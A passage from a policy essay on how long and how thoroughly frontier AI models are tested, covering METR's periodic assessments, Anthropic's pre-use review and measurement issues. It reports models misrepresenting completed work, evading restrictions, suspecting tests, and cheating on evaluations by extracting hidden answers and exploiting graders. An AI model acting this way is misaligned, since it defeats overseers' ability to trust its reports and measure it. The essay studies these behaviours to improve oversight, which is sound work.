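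Hashim and colleagues report that two other bills would also let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. Like the MONITOR Act, the revised FRONTIER Act relies on independent organisations, but it sets no binding federal safety standards. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, a Senate draft from September would have done so.

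Campaigners in the United States have likewise focused more on making tests compulsory than on how long they should last. In a September letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports and others in calling for mandatory, independent evaluations and more examination of models before deployment, but they did not specify a minimum testing period.

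### Can one period suit every model?

Critics of a fixed period point out that models and tests differ too much for one period to suit them all. A small model derived from one that a developer has already tested may need only an afternoon of automated checks. A laboratory trial with novices takes months, so a 20-day period could not include one. Twenty business days would have been about right for Astra, since OpenAI announced its conclusion 25 days, or about 17 business days, after its first warning. But Astra's danger was in hacking, and testers can run most hacking experiments on computers.

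Supporters can reply that developers may test for longer than the minimum, and should do so where the risk calls for it. The Code also avoids much of the waste by reducing the duties for similar models and letting developers reuse earlier work. On this reading, the objection applies to a rigid rule, and a minimum testing period doesn't have to be rigid.

But a more flexible rule guarantees less, because a developer that decides for itself what counts as a suitable period does so under the same launch pressure that the rule was supposed to relieve. The developer must tell the AI Office what access and resources it gave its testers, and must justify any use of the lighter route, but the AI Office may read this only after launch. A regulator could largely fix this by keeping 20 days as the default and requiring developers to submit, before release, their reasons for a shorter test.

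A minimum could also become the usual testing period. A developer that might have given evaluators six weeks with a worrying model could give them only four, knowing that nobody would call it too short. This is a reason to combine the minimum with requirements for the quality of the tests, as the Code does.

### Does a minimum period favour large companies?

A month's delay hurts start-ups more than large developers. A large developer earns money from its existing models while it waits, and has the staff to start testing early. A start-up with one model and little cash may lose customers or investors. If only the largest companies can afford the wait, a minimum testing period protects them from competition.

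One answer is that the rule applies to few companies. The Code's chairs said in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers. Training a model at that level is already expensive, so a month of testing adds only modestly to the cost. But the AI Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the chairs warned that this threshold may soon cover models well behind the leading ones. The burden on smaller firms depends on whether the EU updates that threshold.

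The Code lets small companies write less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations. It doesn't give them a shorter testing period, which is reasonable because a small company's model can be just as dangerous as a large one's.

American legislators have tried to spare small firms by basing their obligations on size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) says the original FRONTIER Act, from July, set requirements by developer size. The draft Great American AI Act would cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A revenue limit protects start-ups but would also exempt a well-funded newcomer that had built a powerful model and not yet sold anything.

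A common minimum can also help careful companies. Without one, a developer that tests for a month may lose customers to a rival that tests for three days. If both have to wait, neither gains by cutting the test short. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, makes a similar case for a law requiring independent monitors inside every AI company. A minimum protects careful companies only where it applies, though, because a developer could launch in the United States first and in Europe a month later.

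The Code's lighter route gives established developers an advantage because they can use one of their own earlier models as the reference. A newcomer has no earlier model and probably doesn't know enough about a rival's closed model to use that instead. It may therefore have to arrange outside tests for a model no more capable than one an established company could release without them.

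## The case for thorough testing on a schedule separate from launches

A minimum testing period is set by counting back from the day a developer puts a model on the market. Staff may have worked with the model for weeks by then, and the developer will keep changing it afterwards. METR, Apollo Research and the research organisation GovAI therefore want outside evaluators to do their most thorough testing on a regular schedule or continuously, regardless of launch plans.

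METR argued in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that a model used inside an AI company could sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers or persuade people to help it. Some of this could happen during training, so a test just before release would come too late. METR compares AI developers to laboratories that study dangerous pathogens, which must take precautions long before anyone uses their work outside. If companies also develop models in secret, the public is exposed to a risk it doesn't know about.

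Events in 2026 fit this argument. Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its limited release. The July break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's evaluations, before any customer was involved. METR's president discussed the incident and similar patterns across the industry at a Senate hearing in September (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

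Launch tests also go out of date as people find better ways to use a released model. In *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) still think evaluation before release is necessary, but they would shift the focus of oversight to staged release, live monitoring, incident handling and repeated authorisation of models already in use.

The argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. METR makes it about misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions and can do harm wherever it runs. But a novice who wants help with a biological weapon usually can't get it from a model that only the company's staff can use. The risk of misuse by the public therefore still jumps at release, unless someone steals the model first.

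### What launch tests leave open

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reported no significant increase in safety risk compared with existing models. METR, which had also tested the model, said that its tests alone could not rule out large-scale risk. These statements are compatible because OpenAI was comparing the model with others, while METR was asking whether task scores were enough to call it safe. Task scores don't show how a company uses a model internally, who monitors it, or how soon a stronger one will replace it.

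METR tried to cover some of this when it tested GPT-5 that summer. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR considered near-future models as well as GPT-5. It had OpenAI fill in an "assurance checklist", and the answers made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. It also used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. METR expected the method to need a lot more work as models improved.

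The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that test results before release do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use. One reason is that models increasingly distinguish tests from real work. Verma and Tkeshelashvili report that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behaviour tests, Mythos Preview considered, without saying so, that it might be in a test. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. More days of the same testing would not show whether it does, but records of the model's ordinary work inside the company might.

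### METR's Frontier Risk Report

For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together, on a schedule separate from their launches. The assessment window ran from 16 February to 16 March 2026, and METR published the report on 19 May. METR examined how much risk the AI agents working inside these companies posed during that window, whether or not the companies planned to sell them.

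The companies let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the reasoning the models write out before answering. The companies also shared non-public information, such as how their staff used the models. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* describes the evidence gathered on each of three questions.

| Question | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| What could the agents do? | Six benchmarks, four of them METR's own; eight open-ended challenges; the companies' accounts of internal use |
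| Would they attempt harm? | Incidents from system cards, from METR's own tests and from private company reports; the incentives that training creates |
| Would safeguards stop them? | Details of the companies' monitoring; experiments on how far a model's written reasoning can mislead; hands-on testing by a METR researcher inside Anthropic |

METR gave little weight to standard tests of whether models tend to misbehave, or to staged demonstrations of misbehaviour. It relied more on what agents had done during real tasks, including cases the companies had not made public. A team hired to test one model in the two weeks before its launch would have little evidence of this kind, because the model would hardly have been used.

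METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about how they use AI tools at work. It then wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide which of their non-public evidence METR disclosed, but METR says they had no editorial control over the public report.

METR thinks the wider evidence let it put an upper bound on the risk without the caveats that its earlier projects needed. It considers periodic assessment of a whole company much more promising for misalignment than the usual assessment of a single model at release. METR is judging its own method, though, and nobody has run both kinds of assessment on the same models to compare them. The project showed that four competing companies would give the same outsiders access to their internal models at the same time, which would not have happened if testing had been tied to launches.

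METR also expected the risk to grow substantially within months as capabilities improved, so the limit on risk would need to be reassessed even if none of the four companies released anything.

#### From one exercise to a routine

METR ran a second exercise from August to October 2026 and now proposes a standing arrangement with three parts. Evaluators would analyse a developer's internal incidents and check whether its training may be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. They would examine whether agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing. They would also estimate how much AI is speeding up the company's own research, because faster progress makes any finding go out of date sooner.

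GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. In an embedded assessment, evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee. GovAI argues that this can make assessments deeper and also more secure, because the developer can apply its own security controls to the evaluators.

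Anthropic began giving a METR team such access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though it accepts model access and free computing on the models from their developers.

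Evaluators given deep access can't always publish the evidence they see. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential information from speeding up other developers. METR had kept the right to say that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know whether the missing evidence affects the findings, but they still have to trust METR's judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) objects to relying on such judgments because the field has no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and she doubts it can develop safety standards from judgments that outsiders can't examine.

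### Testing before staff use a model

If harm can begin inside the company, the first deadline for testing is the day staff get the model. Anthropic used to let staff use a version as soon as checks during training suggested it was ready. With Mythos Preview, it added the 24-hour review, in which a team examined the model before staff could use it in tools such as Claude Code, where it could act on the company's systems.

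Specialists in alignment, interpretability (the study of a model's internal workings) and security ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. They had the model redo a week of real requests that staff had made to earlier coding agents. They altered one version to make it less likely to suspect it was being tested, then observed how it behaved. They also checked whether the model was deliberately scoring low on dangerous capability evaluations. Security staff tried to get it to steal weights or cryptographic keys, and it refused. The team found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but the model sometimes misrepresented its work, for instance by claiming to have completed steps it hadn't. Research leaders reviewed the findings and lifted the block.

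Anthropic later concluded that the review had missed the most concerning behaviours, which were discovered only when staff used the model under monitoring. Testers had not tried it on enough of the long tasks that worried them most. Limiting access to a small group kept the model contained but also reduced the variety of work it did, and a one-day deadline focused attention on blatant failures.

Rarity was another obstacle. Monitoring of internal use found that the model tried to get around restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of its responses. Suppose each task has an independent one in 10,000 chance of producing a behaviour. Testers who examine 2,000 tasks have about an 18% chance of seeing it, and would need about 30,000 for a 95% chance. They can improve their chances by designing tasks that provoke the behaviour, but only if they already have some idea what to look for.

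Anthropic still thought the one-day review worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models, rehearsing on an earlier version so that faulty tests don't use up the day. A day is enough to catch a model that openly tries to steal its own weights. For subtler problems, both the review and the case for letting staff use the model depend on the monitoring that follows.

### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

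In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), set out principles for a law on frontier AI and announced steps the company had taken on its own. Several of them apply before a model is released or even exists.

Under the proposed law, companies would have to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or testers they license would examine the models, and the government could block internal training and use as well as commercial release. A significantly more capable model would also face a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, before its developer could use it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait considerably.

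The wait is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better successors, which in turn build better ones. It would also help evaluators, because a developer that cannot yet use its new model for its most valuable internal purpose has less to lose by letting outsiders test it, and 60 days is long enough for most kinds of test described earlier, though not for the longest human trials.

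Anthropic has adopted a much shorter version as an experiment. It has promised that, for the first 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Staff could still use the model for other work during that time, so the wait does not replace the review before internal use.

Anthropic also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model until at least January, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted at least six weeks to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident prompted the decision. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race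 where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company separately paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used a model of AI progress to estimate how far such measures would push back dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives these medians:

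| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait from January 2027, applied to every improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The group estimates that the six-week training delay would make dangerous capabilities arrive only two to three days later, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. A wait, by contrast, slows the research, and does so again with each new model. All these estimates are uncertain, and the estimate for the longer wait depends on what Lifland calls generous assumptions about how widely it would apply.

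Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days almost absurdly short. He supposes that there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extreme capabilities. Six 14-day waits would total 84 days.

Delaying dangerous capabilities by a few days does little to slow them down, but six weeks can still help safety work if the company uses the time well. Outsiders have trouble telling whether it does. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would now spend its computing power on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that a false public statement would probably lead a whistleblower to come forward. Evaluators embedded in the company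 could check more directly by looking at what its computers were doing in December.

### Models launched between reports

A weakness of periodic assessment is that a developer may finish and release a dangerous model just after the evaluators leave. Anthropic's risk report of 24 February 2026 did not mention Mythos Preview, which the company's staff began using that day. Anthropic released a separate assessment of the model's risks in April.

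Writing up the results makes the gap longer. METR's first report came out 64 days after its assessment window closed, and Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to its partners by then. With a similar lag and a report every six months, the newest published evidence would be about two months old when it appeared and about eight months old just before the next report. Quarterly reports would cut the maximum to about five months. Reviews of companies' own reports add more delay. METR published its review of Anthropic's August report in November, when the models it covered were almost four months old.

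Supporters of periodic testing can answer that evaluators could study the company in depth on a regular schedule and also run a quick check before each new model launches. METR already does both. It published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, between its two periodic exercises, and one of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, during the second exercise.

Regular thorough testing makes the quick pre-release check more informative. An evaluator who already knows how a company monitors its agents, and how far the last models were from defeating those safeguards, can ask whether the new model is different enough to change that conclusion. If the new model were much more capable, the next full assessment would have to happen sooner, and this would protect people only if the developer delayed release until it was finished.

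The combination therefore still depends on the quick tests described earlier, and if one misses a jump in ability, everyone will be relying on an obsolete report. Evaluators also have to predict how long their conclusions will last. Cotra thinks it is hard to be confident about how large the risk could get even over a few months, which counts against a six-month interval and, to some extent, a quarterly one. Continuous assessment comes closest to solving this problem, but it would keep scarce evaluators busy inside every leading company all year.

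Testing before a launch also gives evaluators some leverage that scheduled testing lacks. The developer wants to release its model, so a regulator or an internal committee can refuse permission until the tests are good enough. When a scheduled test produces a bad result mid-quarter, there is no pending release to block, and the company may already depend on the model for its daily work. This is one reason GovAI wants clear procedures for escalating serious findings. Amodei's proposed law would let the government stop internal use, although Lifland expects disputes over when it should do so, because no one can yet prove much about these risks. Until the government has that power, METR and other outside evaluators can publish what a company lets them disclose, but they cannot make it stop using a model.

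## How much results change with more testing time

All three views on testing depend on how far a quick test falls short of a thorough one. A developer can cover the shortfall with a safety margin if it is small and steady, but somebody has to measure it each time if it is large or differs a lot between models. Evaluators rarely test one model for different lengths of time and compare the results, so most of the evidence is about the individual steps that extra time allows, such as repairing tools, raising the computing budget and checking scores.

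### Why a test shows at least what a model can do

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper bound. If a model breaks into a practice computer system, the tester knows it has that ability, but a failure shows only that it failed with that prompt, those tools and that budget. Nobody has a principled way to tell whether a test has drawn out a model's best performance, and someone may later find a better prompt or train the model a little further.

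On a cybersecurity benchmark called CyberSecEval 2, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model new agent software, which passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. The model then exploited 71% of the buffer overflows on a single attempt and all of them when it had several attempts.

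Even the lower bound holds only if the success was genuine. A model that saw the answers in training, or tricked the scoring program, may score above its real ability.

To assess misuse, testers only need to know what a realistic attacker could get out of a model, not the most it could ever do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a test could establish this in principle, if the testers were better than the attackers at drawing out abilities. Testers can gain this advantage by using a version of the model without refusal training, or by training it further. They lose the advantage if someone steals the weights, and a state with large resources might outdo them anyway. The problem is harder for a model that acts on its own, because it may use its abilities better than any tester has managed to.

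### Bad luck and faulty set-ups

A model may fail a task through bad luck, or because something in the test stopped it. More runs help only with bad luck.

Suppose a model tries a task n times and fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the success rate at which this chance falls to 5%, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

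| Failures in a row | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

After ten failures, the model might still have a success rate of about 26%. At that rate, an attacker who can easily retry would have a 95% chance of at least one success in ten tries. A 3% success rate gives the same chance over 100 tries. A tester who wants to rule out success by a persistent attacker therefore has to make many more tries than the attacker would.

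The formula assumes that the tries are independent and equally likely to succeed. Five runs on each of 20 tasks don't count as 100 such tries, because some tasks are much harder than others. Repeating the same tasks also doesn't measure performance on other tasks.

*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on a joint exercise by government institutes and agencies from Singapore, the UK, Japan and elsewhere that measured how much repetition helps. Two unnamed models attempted two sets of hacking exercises, Intercode and Cybench, ten times. Uncertainty about the average success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so ten attempts were not significantly better than five. Results on individual tasks were much less stable. One model solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and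 the other model did the same on 39. A tester who ran each task once could therefore have estimated the average correctly but misjudged many individual tasks.

The gain from repairing a faulty set-up is calculated differently. Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 tasks. The tester reads the 70 failures and finds that 49 (70%) have a cause that the tester can fix, such as a tool that crashes. If half of those 49 attempts succeed after the repairs, that adds 24.5 passes on average and raises the score from 30% to 54.5%.

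More runs would not have revealed this, because if a tool crashes whenever the model calls it, the model fails on the thousandth run for the same reason as on the first. With 100 independent tasks, a score of 30% has a 95% range of about 21% to 39%, and with 10,000 tasks the range would shrink to about 29% to 31%. Neither range includes 54.5%, so the extra tasks would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. A run of 100 straight failures puts the success rate below 3% only for that set-up, and a model with working tools might do far better.

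The 24.5-point gain is larger than the 20-point shortfall that used up the whole safety margin in the earlier worked example.

### What METR found when it repaired its tools

The figures in that example resemble METR's results from 2024. METR examined 152 failed runs by OpenAI's GPT-4o. It judged that 68 (45%) came from real limits of the model and that 78 (51%) were "spurious" failures, which general improvements to the set-up could easily fix. The other six needed task-specific changes.

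METR had about ten days to test o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. METR found that the model did not outperform the best public model it had already tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on what o1-preview could do. A small amount of work on the agent software had already raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

Much the same happened three months later, when METR tested an early version of o1. *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the findings from OpenAI's system card. Once METR tailored its agent software to the model, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. In thezvi's reading, minor tuning raised it from the one-hour level to the two-hour level. METR still thought around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious.

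In some of those failures, the model did not use tools correctly, and METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training. OpenAI could have shared those formats without giving METR more time. "Spurious" is also a broad label. Based on work with earlier models, one METR researcher estimated that a small effort could fix about half of the spurious failures.

METR later published time horizons for these models.

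| Model | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 18 minutes | 9–35 minutes |
| o1-preview | 22 minutes | 11–40 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 29 minutes | 13–58 minutes |
| o1, after elicitation | 39 minutes | 18–82 minutes |

In these figures o1-preview is only slightly ahead of the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two ranges overlap almost entirely. METR's first judgment of o1-preview therefore held up fairly well, even though METR could not rule out a much higher ability at the time. The 39-minute figure for o1 is consistent with the earlier two-hour figure, because the earlier one compared the model with people working under a time limit, who may have failed many of the longer tasks.

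The same figures appear in a June 2025 evaluation of six DeepSeek and Qwen models, which are Chinese models with downloadable weights. METR spent about one workday on elicitation for each model, then ran it eight times on each of 131 tasks, or 1,048 runs per model. DeepSeek's newest model had a time horizon of 31 minutes, and METR concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as the leading models of late 2024. METR warned that it had spent less time on elicitation than for some earlier models, and that these models might perform much better with other agent software. Part of the gap between 31 minutes for DeepSeek and 39 for o1 may therefore come from differences in the evaluators' effort, and another thousand runs would not have shown how large that part is.

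Estimating the effect of repairs without making them can give inaccurate results. In the worked example, counting all 49 fixable failures as passes would give a score of 79%, far above the 54.5% the model achieved after the repairs. METR's guide to testing warns that such corrections can overstate a model's abilities if the tester treats real failures as spurious. They can also understate its abilities, because some easily fixed weaknesses never show up as a specific failure. Either way, the work takes a lot of labour, and unlike extra runs it needs people who can work out why an attempt failed.

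### Better prompts and agent software

Project Naptime's result might suggest that better agent software always produces large gains. More recent experiments have found much smaller ones.

METR (2026) compared its own general-purpose agent software with two products that developers had built for their own models: Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5. The evaluators resampled the results many times to see how often each product came out ahead. Claude Code beat METR's simple agent in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate agent in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant, although many people had expected the products to do better.

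The products may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for work in which a person often checks in. For example, GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs by offering further help, although there was no user. METR also thought some minor changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might help moderately.

Seah and colleagues tried two prompt variations. One told the models to reason in steps, and the other also gave them a worked example. Neither helped. On Intercode, one model's average success rate fell from 67.5% with the original prompt to about 62% with either variation. The other model's fell from 56.5% to 55.6% with step-by-step instructions and 50.8% with the worked example.

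One possible reason is that developers now train models to use tools and plan long tasks, so the models depend less on outside help. Barnett and Thiergart expected this might happen, though they were very unsure. If so, quick tests in 2026 miss less because they lack clever software than quick tests in 2024 did. But METR started with software it had been improving for years. An evaluator whose first version has a serious fault could still gain a lot from a week of repairs.

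Faults also matter more when the token limit is low. When Seah and colleagues removed a tool for running Python programs, both models usually found a workaround, such as starting Python from the command line. Success rates fell only slightly, but token use on Intercode rose 13-fold for one model and 120-fold for the other. Under a low limit, a model that could work around a missing tool may run out of tokens before it finishes.

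### Larger computing budgets

In 2024, METR found that agents were worse than people at turning a larger budget into better results. For hacking tasks, this changed with the models released around November 2025. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published by the UK institute AISI in March 2026, describes tests in which AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger budgets than usual, up to 50 million tokens per attempt in AISI's tests. The software summarised earlier work along the way so that the model could keep track of a long task. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

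Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. Another five points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, so the success rate keeps rising, but each gain takes more tokens than the last.

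AISI has since measured how the token budget affects its own version of the time horizon, the length of hacking task that a model completes 80% of the time. Its July 2026 briefing, *More compute, more capability*, estimates that raising the cap from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifts the horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14.

More testing time has a large effect on results because longer tasks need more tokens. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person one minute, millions for one that takes an hour and billions for one that takes a week. A fixed token cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated network attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

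A low token cap can also make models seem to improve more slowly than they do. For models released over the past year, the trend in AISI's time horizon was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. A developer that always tests with the smaller budget may therefore underestimate two parts of its safety margin, the elicitation shortfall and the monthly growth.

#### Gains outside hacking

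In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested whether the same thing happens in other fields. They gave six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, large budgets on five benchmarks. Each model made ten attempts at every task and could submit answers repeatedly. On half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was right or, on the medical benchmark, the answer's score. The table compares results at the usual budget, or the top of the usual range, with results at the larger budget.

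| Benchmark | What it tests | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks on the command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
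| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two computer benchmarks gained little partly because testers already run them with large budgets. AISI reports that going from 1 million tokens to 10 million still raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench, by contrast, has a tiny usual budget, yet all six models had stopped improving within it. The gains on the other benchmarks varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath result comes from only 12 problems.

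McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of a model's submissions was right, and a model could make up to 999. In a secondary analysis of the attempts without feedback, they counted only the first or last submission, and success rates fell on most benchmarks. Counting any correct submission is reasonable for hacking, where an attacker can usually see whether an attack has worked. It may exaggerate how much a model helps a novice in biology, who might have to spend weeks in a laboratory finding out which of several suggested procedures works. AISI also suspects that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work. The cyber results are therefore weak evidence about how much a short biology test would miss.

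#### Money instead of days

Testers can get most of this improvement without a longer testing period by running attempts in parallel. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, a run cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five runs on each of 71 hacking tasks would cost about $3,550 at that average. Supporters of quick tests can fairly argue that many published scores were low because the budgets were small, and that a few days of testing with a large budget would have raised them.

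A tester can split the budget for a single task into several short attempts, run in parallel, instead of making one long attempt. McFadyen and colleagues found that this worked best on question sets and worst on tasks where the model has to build on its earlier actions in a computer environment. Testing a long attack therefore still takes a long run, which limits how much a tester can do in parallel, and someone has to keep the test environment stable until the run ends.

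A tester may also want results at the small budget, because they are a better guide to what attackers with little money could do. Those attackers may not be able to afford the tens of millions of tokens per attempt that well-funded ones can, though more people will be able to as prices fall.

#### When extra tokens are wasted

In the joint government exercise, the success rate on Cybench barely changed when testers doubled the 2.5-million-token cap, even though one of the two models had hit that cap in about 81% of its failed attempts. Both models' gains had levelled off before 1 million tokens. In 55% of its runs, the model that kept hitting the cap repeated nearly the same reasoning from one step to the next at least once.

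METR's software tests gave similar results. Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when it had 32 million tokens in Claude Code instead of 8 million. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model from November 2025, improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens per attempt.

These findings are compatible with AISI's, since the tasks and models differed and AISI reports that older models levelled off early. But they show that a tester can't choose a sufficient budget in advance by copying someone else's. Testers can instead plot success against tokens and see whether the line is still rising at the cap. AISI is trying to define minimum budgets on this basis, and to predict results at high budgets from runs with smaller ones.

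### Reading the transcripts and correcting the scores

A transcript records what a model did during an attempt, so a tester who reads it can find faults in the test that the score doesn't show. When METR compared agent software, it found that its scoring program had rejected some correct answers because they contained stray spaces or line breaks. In the joint government exercise, an AI system read the Intercode transcripts and flagged failed attempts to reach the internet on almost all of the roughly 40 hard tasks, but on very few of the easy ones. Some of the hard tasks may therefore have been hard because the sealed environment lacked something the model needed. The testers only had time to run this scan on one of the two sets of exercises.

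METR's two-week evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives an idea of how much such corrections can matter. METR had an AI monitor check 385 runs for cheating, meaning exploiting the scoring or the test environment instead of solving the task. The monitor flagged 27, and staff who read them confirmed cheating in 14. METR also reviewed many failures of an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or required something the agent did not have.

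| How METR treated the results | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| Cheating counts as failure (main result) | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| The same, without the seven faulty tasks | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success | About 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Cheating counts as success, without the faulty tasks | About 5 hours 15 minutes |

The 14 cheating runs were only about 4% of those checked, but how they were scored changed the estimate by around an hour. None of the corrections changed METR's conclusion, because a tester can tolerate large errors when a model is far below the danger level. METR's aggressive forecast had OpenAI's models reaching a time horizon of about 13 hours within six months, and METR thought even 20 hours would be too short for the catastrophic risks it was examining.

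Removing the faulty tasks also raised the time horizon of the older GPT-5 by about 28%, the same proportion as for the new model. A fault that affects two models equally has little effect on a comparison between them. This supports using quick relative assessments, provided the older model took the same faulty test.

Cheating had a much larger effect in June 2026, when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard agent. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests that would determine its score.

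| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring cheating attempts has a weakness. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

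METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Repeating the same tasks would probably not have produced one, because the model could have kept cheating. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester with more time could rewrite the tasks, close the loopholes and run the model again. METR (2026) had already rewritten some tasks to close loopholes in January.

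METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, which suggested the model was not far ahead of its competitors.

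## How much testing time developers and outside evaluators have had

Developers seldom publish how much time testers had with a model, so METR's ten days with o1-preview are a rare public figure. The evidence on testing time comes from press reports, scattered lines in system cards and evaluators' own accounts. It covers outside testers better than developers' own staff.

### From six months to a few days

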